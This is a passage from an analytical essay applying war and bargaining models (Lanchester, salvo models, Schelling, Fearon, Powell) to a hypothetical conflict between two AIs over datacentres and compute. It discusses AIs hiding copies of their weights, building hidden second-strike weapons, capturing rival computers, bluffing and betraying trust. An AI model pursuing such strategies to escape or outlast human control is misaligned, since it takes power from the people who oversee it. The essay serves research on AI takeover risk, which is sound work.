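Chance makes complete mutual ruin less likely. In Kearney and Martin's version of the battle, one side gets ahead by luck and stays ahead, so someone always wins. When 100 units fight 100, the winner keeps about 33 on average. The surviving share shrinks in larger battles, and when 10,000 fight 10,000, the winner keeps about 1,050. But an AI with a tenth of its forces and no remaining rival may be able to rebuild and pursue its goals. If so, the war would be terrible for both sides but would not amount to mutual destruction.

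MacKay reports that the model fits real battles rather poorly, including the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. Researchers have tried more flexible versions, but the best fit varies enormously from battle to battle, and he considers such models of little use for predicting a particular outcome. The figures above give reason to expect that the winner of a close fight would suffer heavy losses, but they should not be used to estimate how heavy.

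### Weapons that destroy both sides at once

In Lanchester's model, armies wear each other down gradually, so the losing side also loses its ability to do damage. By contrast, an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) describes missile exchanges as pulses of combat power rather than continuous attrition. *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) calculates the number of ships a fleet loses to one salvo by dividing the number of missiles that get past its defences by the number of hits it takes to put a ship out of action.

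Suppose A has 20 ships and B has 10. Each ship can fire six missiles and shoot down one, and two hits will sink it. If both fleets fire at the same moment, A shoots down 20 of B's 60 missiles, and the remaining 40 are enough to sink all of A's ships. A's 120 missiles sink all of B's ships, so both fleets are destroyed even though A's was twice as large.

In general, if the ships are of equal quality, both fleets sink as long as the larger is no more than f / (d + s) times the size of the smaller. Here f is the number of missiles each ship fires, d is the number it can shoot down, and s is the number of hits needed to sink it. In the example, this limit is 6 / (1 + 2) = 2. If each ship fired only three missiles, the limit would be 1, and only equal fleets would destroy each other. Mutual destruction therefore requires nearly equal sides when defences roughly keep up with weapons, but can happen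 between much less equal sides when weapons are far ahead.

In this example, who fires first matters even more than how many ships each side has. If B's 10 ships fire first, they sink all 20 of A's and lose nothing. If the fleets are equal, the one that fires first also sinks the other without losses, so a war between equally powerful sides could do little damage to the side that started it.

### Where these models may not fit AIs

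In all of these models, a destroyed unit is never replaced. But an AI can restart a lost copy from a backup if it still has computers to run it on. The units that matter in a war between AIs may therefore be chips, power stations and factories, which take much longer to replace.

An AI might also capture its rival's computers instead of destroying them, and run copies of itself on them. If A starts with 110 datacentres and B with 100, and every datacentre one side loses goes to the other in working order, A ends the war with all 210. Two equal AIs would keep trading datacentres without either getting ahead. A cyberwar of this kind could be more decisive than a conventional war and do far less damage, at least to the winner.

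How well an AI could defend itself against such an attack depends partly on how many flaws its software has. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that cyber attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may have it when both invest heavily. Suppose A's software has ten flaws, A and B each find some of them at random, and A fixes the ones it finds. A is safe only if it has fixed every flaw that B has found. If each finds five, A has a 1 in 252 chance of being safe. If each finds nine, the chance is 1 in 10, and if each finds all ten, A is certain to be safe. The same calculation applies to B's software, so two equally skilled AIs might each be able to break into the other, which would give the advantage to whichever attacked first.

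Lanchester's model also counts only the losses to the two forces, although a war could damage what they are fighting over as well. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017), this damage grows with the weapons that both sides have built, so it depends on the total amount of weaponry as well as on how evenly it is split between them. Under the square law, a force of 200 units fighting 100 loses fewer units than a force of 100 fighting 100, but the first war involves more units and might still wreck more of the datacentres that both sides wanted.

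### Why being able to strike back matters more than equality

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that a nuclear first strike was possible even though both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, which many people in the 1950s assumed would prevent one. However many bombers the United States had, he argued, they could not deter an attack that would destroy them on the ground. To deter the Soviet Union, it needed a *second-strike force*, meaning weapons that could survive a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage in return.

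The economist Thomas Schelling explicitly distinguished equality from stability in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He compared the superpowers to two gunfighters in the Old West. Each could kill the other, but the one who drew first would probably live, so both had a reason to draw quickly. If each could be sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first.

Equal arsenals can be unstable. Suppose A and B each have 100 missiles at known sites, and each missile can destroy two of the enemy's. Whoever fires first needs only 50 to disarm the other side, and has 50 left to threaten it with. Suppose instead that A has 1,000 missiles and B has 50 on submarines that A cannot find. B would lose a long war, but it can still destroy dozens of A's cities after any attack. If that is enough to deter A, and A's own missiles are safe from B, the balance is stable even though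 A has 20 times as many missiles.

Schelling pointed out that larger arsenals can be safer than smaller ones. If each missile has a 90 percent chance of destroying one enemy missile, a side with 10 missiles can expect to have one left after an equal enemy fires everything at it, and a side with 1,000 can expect 100. If it takes 20 missiles to do unacceptable damage, only the larger arsenals deter an attack, although the two sides are equal in both cases.

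A first-strike advantage can cause a war even if neither side wants one. Suppose A and B again have 60 datacentres each if both hold back and can expect 40 each if both attack. A surprise attack now leaves the attacker with only 55 and the victim with 10. Each would rather hold back if it were sure that the other would. But if A thinks there is more than a 1 in 7 chance that B will attack, A does better by attacking. The same is true for B, and each may fear an attack only because it knows that the other fears one. Schelling illustrated this with an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet, when each would prefer that the burglar simply leave.

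If both AIs can retaliate, this reason to attack disappears. Suppose any attack, by either side or both, now leaves each AI with 5 datacentres. If A attacks, it gets 5 whatever B does. If A holds back, it gets 60 if B also holds back, and 5 otherwise. A therefore gains nothing by striking first, however much it fears B, and the same is true for B. This situation is called mutual vulnerability, and the argument does not depend on which AI would have won a longer war.

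### What an AI would need in order to retaliate

Wohlstetter listed the obstacles that a second-strike force must overcome. It has to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach the enemy, get through the enemy's defences and then do enough damage. Most of these obstacles have a counterpart for AIs, and some look easier for an AI to overcome than for a state.

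To survive an attack, an AI can easily hide copies of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, in many places. But a stored copy can't do anything until it has computers to run on, and large clusters of chips use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Identical copies may also share the flaw that let the attacker in. For a secure second-strike force, one that could retaliate after an attack, an AI would probably need smaller or different systems that run separately and already control weapons.

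Those systems would need to know that an attack had happened and who was behind it. A cyberattack is harder to recognize than a missile strike because it might look like an accident or corrupt the systems meant to report it. The systems could have standing orders to retaliate if they lost contact with the rest of the AI. This would make the deterrent harder to disable, but a broken cable or a false alarm could then start the war.

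Cyberweapons may be better for surprise attacks than for deterrence, because if an AI reveals a program it has hidden in its rival's computers, the rival can remove it. An AI could show its rival physical weapons, such as drones and missiles, without making them useless.

Retaliation must also destroy something the rival cares about, and the rival may not care about human lives or the datacentres on Earth. To deter a patient AI with a backup somewhere safe, the victim might have to threaten to eliminate every copy of it, or to leave a third party strong enough to take everything.

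Finally, the attacker must believe its victim would retaliate. In the datacentre example, the victim has 5 left either way, so it gains nothing by destroying what the attacker holds. An unforgiving AI of the kind Clifton describes would retaliate anyway. An ordinary one would have to bind itself in advance, for example by giving the decision to a simpler program it could not override.

These requirements are hard to meet, so two equally powerful AIs would not automatically deter each other. They might both build secure second-strike forces, given time and some warning of the danger. But early on, when both are new and run in a few large datacentres in known locations, a first strike may look much more attractive.

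### More damage, and more reason to avoid it

If neither AI can win by striking first, a war between them is more destructive the closer they are to equal. Suppose two AIs have 200 units of force between them and fight to the finish under the square law. If one has twice as many units as the other, the war destroys about 85 units. If one has 10 percent more, it destroys about 156, and if they are equal, it destroys nearly all 200.

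The greater losses in an equal war also give both AIs more reason to settle. The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' total losses, so a war that destroys 200 units leaves room for many more settlements than one that destroys 85. Most of the difference falls on the stronger side, which might be tempted by an easy victory. It loses about 18 of its 133 units in the unequal war, but with equal power it would lose all 100, as much as its rival.

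Chang and Luo describe an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2014) that supports this to some extent. Participants fought less often when the damage from fighting grew with the amount of weaponry than when it was fixed. This difference had more effect than the price of weapons, and fights were most common when weapons were cheap and the damage was fixed. The participants were people playing for money in a laboratory, so they are a weak guide to how AIs would behave.

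In Chang and Luo's model, both sides build more weapons to protect a settlement than they would to fight a war, and if the war would do little enough damage, both do better by fighting. This is close to Powell's point about the cost of keeping the peace. The reason to fight disappears if a war would be highly destructive, which is another way the prospect of great damage can favour peace.

The chance that two AIs destroy each other is the chance that they go to war multiplied by the chance that the war ruins both. Equal power may lower the chance of war but raise the chance that a war ruins both. Suppose 1 in 20 wars between unequal AIs would ruin both, compared with 1 in 4 between equals. Equality would then make mutual destruction less likely only if it made war less than one-fifth as likely. If both AIs have secure second-strike forces, most all-out wars would ruin both whatever the balance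 of power, so equality would add little to the damage or to the reasons for avoiding war.

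## How uncertainty about relative strength can cause a war

Two AIs, A and B, can agree on a deal that both prefer to war only if they can find one. The least that B will accept depends on its strength and how much it would lose by fighting, and B usually knows more about both than A does. Fearon describes the resulting trade-off for A. Demanding more gets A a better deal if B gives in, but it also makes B more likely to fight.

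### An offer that risks war

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. B is either strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. B knows which it is. A knows only that the two possibilities are equally likely, so it puts each side's chance of winning at 50 percent. A makes one offer, and if B refuses it, they fight.

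A strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war and a weak B expects 30 − 10 = 20, so A has two offers worth considering. If A offers 60, B will accept whether it is strong or weak, leaving A with 40. If A offers 20, a weak B will accept, leaving A with 80, but a strong B will fight, and A then expects only 30 − 10 = 20. The low offer gives A 50 on average, which is more than 40, so A makes it, and half the time the result is a war.

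If A had known B's strength, it would have offered 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one. It would have kept 60 on average and never fought.

A's choice depends on how much a war would cost.

| Cost of war to each side | What A keeps with the safe offer | What A expects from the low offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 |

The low offer is worth 50 to A in every row because a more destructive war hurts A more if B is strong but lets A demand more if B is weak, and the two effects cancel. The safe offer becomes worth more to A as war becomes more destructive. When the damage to each side is 20, A is indifferent between the two offers, and above that it makes the safe one.

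A chance of mutual destruction has a similar effect. Suppose war does no harm except for a chance that it destroys both AIs. The low offer is again worth 50 to A, and A makes the safe offer only if the chance of destruction is above about 29 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, A makes the low offer, war follows half the time, and the two AIs destroy each other 1 time in 8.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give a general rule for games of this kind. Let d be the difference between a strong B's chance of winning and a weak B's, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war as fractions of the prize. A gambles if it thinks the probability that B is strong is less than

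d / (d + c_A + c_B)

In the first example this is 0.4 / 0.6, so A would gamble unless it were at least two-thirds sure that B was strong. If each side's losses from fighting were only a tenth of a percent of what is at stake, as they might be for AIs with ambitions beyond Earth, A would gamble even if it were 99 percent sure that B was strong.

In the first example, war happens only when B is strong and A has a 30 percent chance of winning. But uncertainty can also cause a war between two AIs that both know they are equally strong. Suppose A and B agree that each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and that war would cost A 10. It would cost B either 10 or 40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. B will accept an offer of at least 40 if its cost is 10, and at least 10 if its cost is 40. If A offers 40, it keeps 60. If A offers 10, it keeps 90 half the time and fights a war worth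 40 to it the other half, for an average of 65, so it again risks war. Fearon uses this kind of case against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that states rarely fight if they agree on their relative strength.

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Someone who knew everything A knew could put the chance of war at one half but couldn't predict whether war would break out in this case.

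These examples treat war as all or nothing. In a slower war, A might see B hold out, conclude that B is strong and raise its offer to 60. Fearon notes that a side whose rivals underrate it may fight to show them its strength. A war that begins because A is uncertain of B's strength could therefore end long before it destroys either side. An early end is much less likely if the first exchange of missiles or cyberattacks decides the war within minutes.

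### Why the two sides can't just tell each other

A can't learn B's strength by asking. A weak B gets 20 if it tells the truth and 60 if A believes it is strong, so it will claim to be strong, and A has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proves that B's statement doesn't change the risk of war if B loses nothing by making it and A doesn't choose its demands at random.

He gives the First World War as an example. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", which he would have expected whether or not Russia meant to fight.

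Software agents can bluff too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents deal with each other, warns of agents that exaggerate their need for a shared resource. It also describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over time, then cheats when the stakes are highest. An AI's long record of honesty in small matters is therefore weak evidence that it will be honest when it could gain most of the world's computing power.

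Actions can be more convincing than words if a weak side would not want to take them. States mobilise troops, build weapons and sign alliances partly for this reason. In the first example, a weak B would gain 40 if A believed it was strong, so a signal is sure to convince A only if sending it would make a weak B lose more than 40. Actions that could start a war often meet this test, because a strong side has less to fear from war than a weak side does. A strong B may therefore run a real risk of war just to convince A that it is strong.

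Sometimes a side would rather hide its strength than prove it, because the proof would help its rival. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. An AI with a secret way into its rival's datacentres would have much the same problem, because revealing the way in would help the rival close it.

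### Would capable AIs agree on the odds?

One objection is that powerful AIs would reason too well for uncertainty about relative strength to cause a war. Two rational sides with different private information can reach different estimates, but Robert Aumann showed that they can't knowingly "agree to disagree". If A learns that B's estimate differs from its own, A should suspect that B knows something A doesn't, and revise its estimate.

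But in the first example, A already knows that B is better informed, and it still can't tell whether B is strong. Better reasoning would help only if A could work out B's strength from other evidence, such as how much electricity B uses. B may reason just as well, and it has an incentive to make such evidence misleading.

Goldstein gives seven reasons why people and AIs would find it hard to predict who would win a war between them. Most of these reasons also apply to a war between two AIs.

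| Why the winner is hard to predict | Does it apply between two AIs? |
|---|---|
| AI capabilities are hard to measure | Yes, and each AI can test itself in secret |
| The fighting would be of a new kind, much of it digital | Yes |
| People and AIs have very different strengths and weaknesses | Less, if both AIs run on similar hardware |
| No earlier war between them offers a guide | Yes |
| AIs are opaque, so their plans are hard to foresee | Yes, unless AIs learn to read each other's weights |
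| AIs behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations | Yes |
| AIs make decisions much faster than people | Mostly no |

Goldstein cites papers from 2023 and 2024 that found systematic flaws in *benchmarks*, the standard tests of what AI models can do. His more lasting point is that nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Even with a perfect test of coding ability, A would not know whether B had already found a flaw in A's software.

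As Goldstein acknowledges, two sides can agree on what to expect from a war even when its outcome is hard to predict. Suppose that in the first example B doesn't know its own strength either. B then expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so A offers 40 and keeps 60, and they never fight. Even if both overrate A by the same amount, they will still settle, though B will accept less than it should.

Some of the sources of uncertainty Goldstein lists, such as new weapons and the lack of an earlier war, leave both AIs guessing, which does little harm by itself. Others, such as secret tests and opaque weights, are more dangerous because they can let one AI know what the other doesn't. If doubt about who would win is greatest between equals, as some theorists of war claim, it matters a good deal whether both AIs share that doubt or one knows more than the other.

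Goldstein also expects people and AIs to analyse the same evidence differently, and some people to dismiss the idea that an AI could beat them. Two AIs that learned from similar data by similar methods should differ less in their analysis. But if human governments or companies made the final decisions about war on the AIs' behalf, they could still dismiss the idea that an AI could beat them.

### Proving strength, and what silence gives away

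B could solve the problem of bluffing with evidence that it can't fake. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 percent, and B can prove the true figure to A without losing anything by doing so. If A learned nothing from B's silence, it would assume the average, 50 percent. B would therefore get a better offer by proving a 70 percent chance, so it would do so. A would then take silence to mean that B's chance is 60 percent or less, which lowers the average to 45. This gives B a reason to prove a 60 percent chance too, which lowers the average again, and so on until A can infer that B's chance is 30 percent if it stays silent.

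Economists call this *unraveling*, and Clifton traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. If unraveling works, the possibility of proof is enough to remove the uncertainty that leads to war.

The argument holds only if A knows that B could prove its strength. Otherwise A can't tell whether a silent B is weak or is strong but unable to prove it. B must also lose little by proving its strength, and must gain something from doing so. In the first example B gains nothing, because A offers a strong B exactly the 60 that it expects from war. A would do better to promise 61 to any B that proves its strength, since A would then keep 39 instead of the 20 it expects from fighting a strong B. But once A has seen the proof, it would rather offer 60, so the promise works only if B can trust it.

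*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines situations in which the side that receives evidence would use it to offer the other side the least it would accept. It finds so many possible equilibria that the effect of being able to prove things is hard to predict. In some of them, the side that can disclose evidence ends up worse off than if it had none.

An AI that isn't sure how strong it will turn out to be may resist inspections, even if they would make war less likely. In the offer game, suppose war lowers each side's payoff by 25. A can't see B's strength, so it plays safe and offers B 45. If B's strength becomes visible, A still offers 45 to a strong B but only 5 to a weak one, so B's average falls from 45 to 25, although the AIs don't fight in either case. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a related game, in which an AI can publicly reveal what kind of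 defender an attacker faces. The defender does worse on average than it would without the AI. It would help if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing useful, but without that commitment its silence isn't credible, because it sometimes has an incentive to speak.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

B may also be unable to prove its strength without revealing something that A could use against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse a dispute between two countries in which inspectors who visit one to measure its army will also discover its weak point. An AI that showed a rival its weights to prove its strength might expose its weaknesses in the same way.

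Suppose B is strong and has a weak point in one of two places. If A attacks the weak point, A gains 5 and B loses 15, but if A attacks the other place, A loses 10. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 2.5 on average. But if B allows an inspection, A will learn where the weak point is, offer B 60, and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 45. B expects 60 from war, so it refuses the inspection, A makes its low offer, and they fight.

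If B could reveal its strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary unraveling could still work. Otherwise, B needs *conditional disclosure*, in which it shows A everything only after A has bound itself to a particular deal and to leaving the weak point alone. For example, A might commit to giving B 65 if the inspection shows that B is strong, and 25 if it shows that B is weak. Either way, B gets 5 more than it would have otherwise. A keeps 35 or 75, an average of 55, compared with 50 from gambling.

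DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities always have an efficient equilibrium, whatever private information they start with. Each side submits a *device*, such as a computer program, that checks the other side's device before acting. If the devices match, both sides disclose their private information and carry out the deal. If one side submits a different device, the other discloses nothing and punishes it. The equilibria include every feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure while being punished.

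This extends the result of Kalai and colleagues, which applied to agents that already knew everything relevant about each other. Françoise Forges had earlier studied agents that could make conditional promises but could not check each other's private information. These agents could reach only deals that gave nobody a reason to lie. Verification removes that restriction, which would otherwise rule out the deal above because a weak B would claim to be strong and collect 65.

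The proof does not show which equilibrium the AIs will reach, and some of the possible equilibria are wasteful. Even if both AIs want an efficient deal, they may want different efficient deals.

### How two AIs might inspect each other

If each program's decision depends on whether the other will cooperate, neither program may ever reach a decision. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program simulate the other, with a small chance at each step that it cooperates without checking further. A shared random signal makes both programs do this at the same step.

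This makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the most that either side could win is 100 and the chance of cooperating unconditionally is 1 percent, a cheater could gain at most about 2. A smaller chance would reduce that gain but make the programs simulate each other for longer. The simulations are sure to stop only when the programs cooperate unconditionally at two levels in a row, which at 1 percent takes about 10,000 levels on average. The number of simulated calls also grows exponentially with the number of levels, unless the programs can reuse earlier results.

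A more practical problem is that a program's code may contain the secrets it is supposed to guard. In the 2023 version of their paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI could put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could read each other completely but not act on the outside world. They would report only what the two AIs should do and whatever each had agreed to disclose. If either copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

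B could then keep its weak point secret, though A would learn B's strength from the terms of the deal. Both AIs would also have to trust the box, which might be hard if one of them had built it. Each would need to know that the copy inside was the same as the AI outside, or B could submit a harmless copy and behave differently itself.

### When these methods might not be available

DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and the ability to commit that the theorem requires. They also doubt that AIs trained separately could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. Developers of rival AIs may have little desire to coordinate, especially if they are in rival countries.

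Clifton thinks early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other or design more transparent successors. At that stage they would not be much better than people at solving these problems. Even an AI that knew how to make itself transparent might put it off, because the work would take time and a rival that skipped it could pull ahead.

Computation could also remain an obstacle for much more advanced AIs. Clifton imagines vast AI civilisations whose willingness to fight depends on so many things that it can be discovered only by simulating how they would act in many situations. Such simulations could require a great deal of computation, and even after running them, one civilisation might struggle to verify that the other had disclosed its real private information.

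Clifton warns that a small improvement in disclosure could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent it. Suppose half of all strong Bs can prove their strength, and do so because A gives them slightly more than the minimum they would accept. A silent B is then strong with probability one-third. If war lowers each side's payoff by 10, A makes the low offer to a silent B and fights if that B is strong. The chance of war is 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 2 if no B could prove its strength. If war lowers each side's payoff by 25, A would have avoided war without any disclosure by offering enough to satisfy even a strong B. With partial disclosure, a silent B is likely enough to be weak that A makes the low offer, and the chance of war rises from zero to 1 in 4.

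## What changes when one AI is lastingly stronger

Suppose A is clearly stronger than B, both of them know it, and neither expects the gap to change. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether such an imbalance makes war more or less likely. *Balance-of-power* theory holds that two sides of equal strength deter each other. *Preponderance* theory holds that peace is more secure when one side is far stronger.

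*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) sets out the arguments for a preponderance of power and for a balance of power. A. F. K. Organski, a leading preponderance theorist, wrote that "the greatly stronger side need not fight at all to get what it wants", and that the weaker side would be foolish to attack it. Two equals can each hope to win, so both may be tempted to fight. Arnold Wolfers defended the balance of power because it restrains every country, including those that seem peaceful now. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook, describes a similar view among realists, who think a state with a preponderance of power will impose its will on others because nobody can stop it, and that this leads to war.

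Balance-of-power theory often relies on several weaker states joining to stop the strongest. When only two AIs face each other, the weaker one has no others to join. But Quincy Wright applied the theory to a world of only two states, and expected great instability unless they were nearly equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross. Two AIs on the same internet have no such frontiers.

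Powell points out that each school describes only part of what happens as A becomes more likely to win. B becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but A also demands more. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and war costs each of them 10. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning, B expects 30 from war and will let A have up to 70. If A's chance is 80 percent, B will let A have up to 90. B is then much less likely to fight over a demand for 70, but A may ask for 90, where a small mistake about B's costs is enough to start a war.

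### Power compared with what each side holds

In Powell's model, A and B each hold part of what they dispute. They take turns proposing a new division, and either can attack instead of answering an offer. A has a credible reason to attack only if it expects more from war than it holds now.

Suppose A and B hold 50 datacentres each, A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war for all 100, and war would do each side damage equal to losing 10 datacentres. War is then worth 70 datacentres to A, 20 more than it holds. It is worth only 10 to B, which would much rather keep its 50. If each knows how much damage war would do to the other, B gives A 20 datacentres, A then has nothing to gain by fighting, and they stay at peace.

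If B doesn't know how much a war would cost A, B may offer too little and be attacked. Powell considers a case where each side thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the value of the whole prize. If g is the gap between A's chance of winning and the share A holds, the chance of war is g − g² when g is at most one half, and 1 in 4 when g is larger.

| A's chance of winning | Share A already holds | Chance of war |
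|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 21% |
| 50% | 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 50% | 25% |

Two very unequal AIs are safe in this model if each one's holdings match its chance of winning, but two AIs with equal chances are in danger if one of them holds most of the datacentres. Powell shows that war is least likely when holdings match the chances of winning, whatever each side believes about the other's costs of fighting, as long as neither side likes risk.

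The size of the gap that matters depends on how destructive war would be. If the damage could be worth anything up to a fifth of the prize, rather than all of it, then by the same calculation the chance of war is 1 in 4 once the gap reaches 10 points. If both AIs know that war would do each of them damage worth at least 10 percent of the prize, a gap of less than 10 points gives neither a reason to fight.

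Powell assumes that a concession doesn't change the odds. That assumption fits datacentres poorly, because the 20 that B gives up would also make A stronger. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1997) examines bargaining over such prizes, for example territory that adds to a country's military strength. If B's first concession improves A's odds, A's advantage is no longer fixed, and A may soon have reason to demand another concession.

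### Why other models give different answers

Powell contrasts his result with Fearon's earlier one, in which the balance of power does not affect the chance of war. In Fearon's version, A takes what it wants and B must accept the loss or fight to reverse it, so what B held before doesn't matter.

The earlier example, in which war would do 10 units of damage to A and either 10 or 40 to B, shows why. When the odds move in A's favour, the safe offer and the risky one fall by the same amount, so A still makes the risky offer and the chance of war is still one half.

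This no longer holds when B has little left to give up. If B has a 20 percent chance of winning, the safe offer is only 10, so A can keep 90 without risking war. If A demands everything, it gets 100 half the time and a war worth 70 the other half, an average of 85, so it prefers the safe offer. In this example, war never happens if B's chance of winning is below 30 percent, which supports Organski's view for very lopsided contests but not for milder ones.

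Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman reached a conclusion closer to Organski's by assuming that domestic politics determines how much each state demands. If A's demands don't grow with its strength, greater strength mainly makes B give in more readily. An AI that follows fixed instructions from its developer might keep its demands the same as it grew stronger. An AI that chooses its demands to get as much as it can would probably raise them as its odds improved, as in Powell's model.

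### What the record of wars shows

Powell found that historical studies had reached nearly every possible conclusion about how the balance of power relates to war. Siverson and Tennefoss found that even balances were more peaceful, while Kim and Moul each found them less peaceful. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality favoured peace in the nineteenth century and preponderance favoured it in the twentieth. Mansfield found that war was least likely when power was either evenly balanced or very lopsided. Others found no significant relationship.

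Powell suggested that the studies reached different results partly because they did not account for what each state already held. Suppose rival states in one century hold similar amounts of territory, while in the next century the winners of old wars hold most of it. Equal power would look peaceful in the first century and dangerous in the second. Powell knew of no good way to measure how satisfied a state was with its holdings, so this explanation is hard to test.

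Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) covers every pair of states from 1816 to 1965, a much larger set of cases than studies of selected great powers can use. He compared seven factors that might make war between two states more likely, including shared borders, alliances, wealth, democracy and relative power. When he considered all the factors together, pairs in which neither state was overwhelmingly stronger were more likely to go to war. But this was the fifth most important of the six conditions he listed. Sharing a border mattered most, followed by the absence of an alliance.

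Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, notes that one sentence in Bremer's article says an overwhelming advantage in power makes war more likely. Bremer's tables and conclusion persuaded Ray that Bremer meant less likely. Ray also warns against trusting the order of the factors, because democracy rose from fourth place to first when Bremer's 1993 paper added whether the world had a single dominant power.

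Ray summarises a dozen later models from 1993 to 2002, eleven of which included the ratio of the two states' capabilities. In eight of these, conflict was less common when one state was much stronger, in one it was more common, and in two there was no significant relationship. Most of these models concerned militarised disputes, which can involve a threat or a brief clash, rather than wars. Bremer's 1993 results show that a factor can affect disputes and wars differently.

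*State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that equality itself causes disputes. The difference in strength between neighbouring states tends to stay about the same over time, so it largely reflects conditions when the states formed. Two countries that emerge from the same collapsing empire, for example, might have similar armies and an unsettled border. They could fight over the border even if their equality played no part. Once the study accounted for these conditions, in any of several ways, it found no link between parity and disputes from 1816 to 2001, or between parity and wars.

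Two companies that build AIs at about the same time, with similar methods, may produce systems that are nearly equal in power and have not yet settled who controls what. If such pairs fought more than others, the cause might be the unsettled control rather than the equal power, since both could result from the AIs having appeared so recently.

This record gives modest support to the view that a large imbalance of power prevents disputes, and much weaker support to the view that it prevents wars. It is also an imperfect test of power parity, because counting capabilities such as soldiers and industry measures a state's resources rather than its chances of winning. If weak states usually give way before a dispute begins, a low rate of disputes reveals little about how a conflict between unequal sides ends once it starts.

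### Why doubt may be greatest between equals

A large gap in power could also reduce the risk of conflict by making the likely winner obvious. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, combined a simple bargaining model with historical data and concluded that differences in what the two sides know are greatest when their power is nearly equal, which makes militarised conflict more likely.

The contest success function, which turns the two sides' forces into a chance of winning, shows when this should be true. Suppose A has 100 units and knows only that B has either 90 or 110. If m, which measures how decisive an advantage is, equals 10, then A's chance of winning is 74 percent against the smaller force and 28 percent against the larger. A small uncertainty about B's force therefore leaves A in serious doubt about who would win. If A has 200 units, its chance is above 99.7 percent in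 either case. With war costs of 10 on each side, B would rather give up the entire prize than fight, so A's uncertainty no longer matters.

If luck plays a larger part and m is only 1, the balance of power makes little difference. With 100 units, A's chance of winning is 53 percent against the smaller force and 48 percent against the larger. With 200 units, the chances are 69 and 65 percent. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for contests where a small advantage is decisive, which might include a war between AIs with many independent copies.

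A large advantage also does not remove doubt about how much the weaker side is willing to suffer. A may be almost certain that it would win without knowing whether B would surrender at once or destroy everything it could reach.

### What the weaker AI can keep

If A is stronger and the two settle, B can get at most, in Fearon's model, its chance of winning times the value of the stakes, plus what A would lose by fighting. Suppose the stakes are worth 100 and A would lose 10 by fighting. If A has an 80 percent chance of winning, B can keep up to 30. If A is certain to win, B can still keep up to 10. B may get much less if A can make a final offer that B must either accept or fight over.

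In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Elara-3 gives up 75 percent of outer space to two AIs that it would probably beat, again because it would lose a lot by fighting.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) adds another source of leverage, which is the stronger side's dependence on the weaker. The paper models a bargain between humanity and a far more capable AI. If the AI doesn't care about people, it will concede resources only because it depends on what they supply or because they could damage it if talks failed. The largest share it will concede is the sum of what it would lose in these two ways.

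Mohseni writes about humans and AI, but the calculation also works for two AIs. Suppose B runs the only factory that makes a certain chip, and A would be 15 percent less productive without it. B could also do damage that would reduce A's output by another 10 percent of its full level. If talks fail and A takes all the resources, it will produce 75 percent of what it could have produced with B's help. A is therefore willing to leave B up to 25 percent of the resources in return for that help.

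Being needed by the stronger AI, A, probably protects the weaker AI, B, less than it protects people, at least at first. People currently supply labour, institutions and infrastructure that A may be unable to replace. B mostly does the same kinds of work as A, and A can run more copies of itself on any computers it captures. For A to depend on it, B would need to control something physical that A could not quickly rebuild.

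B would also need to be the only supplier. Mohseni shows that if several identical suppliers compete, each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the product. If a third AI made the same chip, A could bargain each supplier down by threatening to buy from the other. The suppliers could avoid this by selling jointly, provided neither made a separate deal with A.

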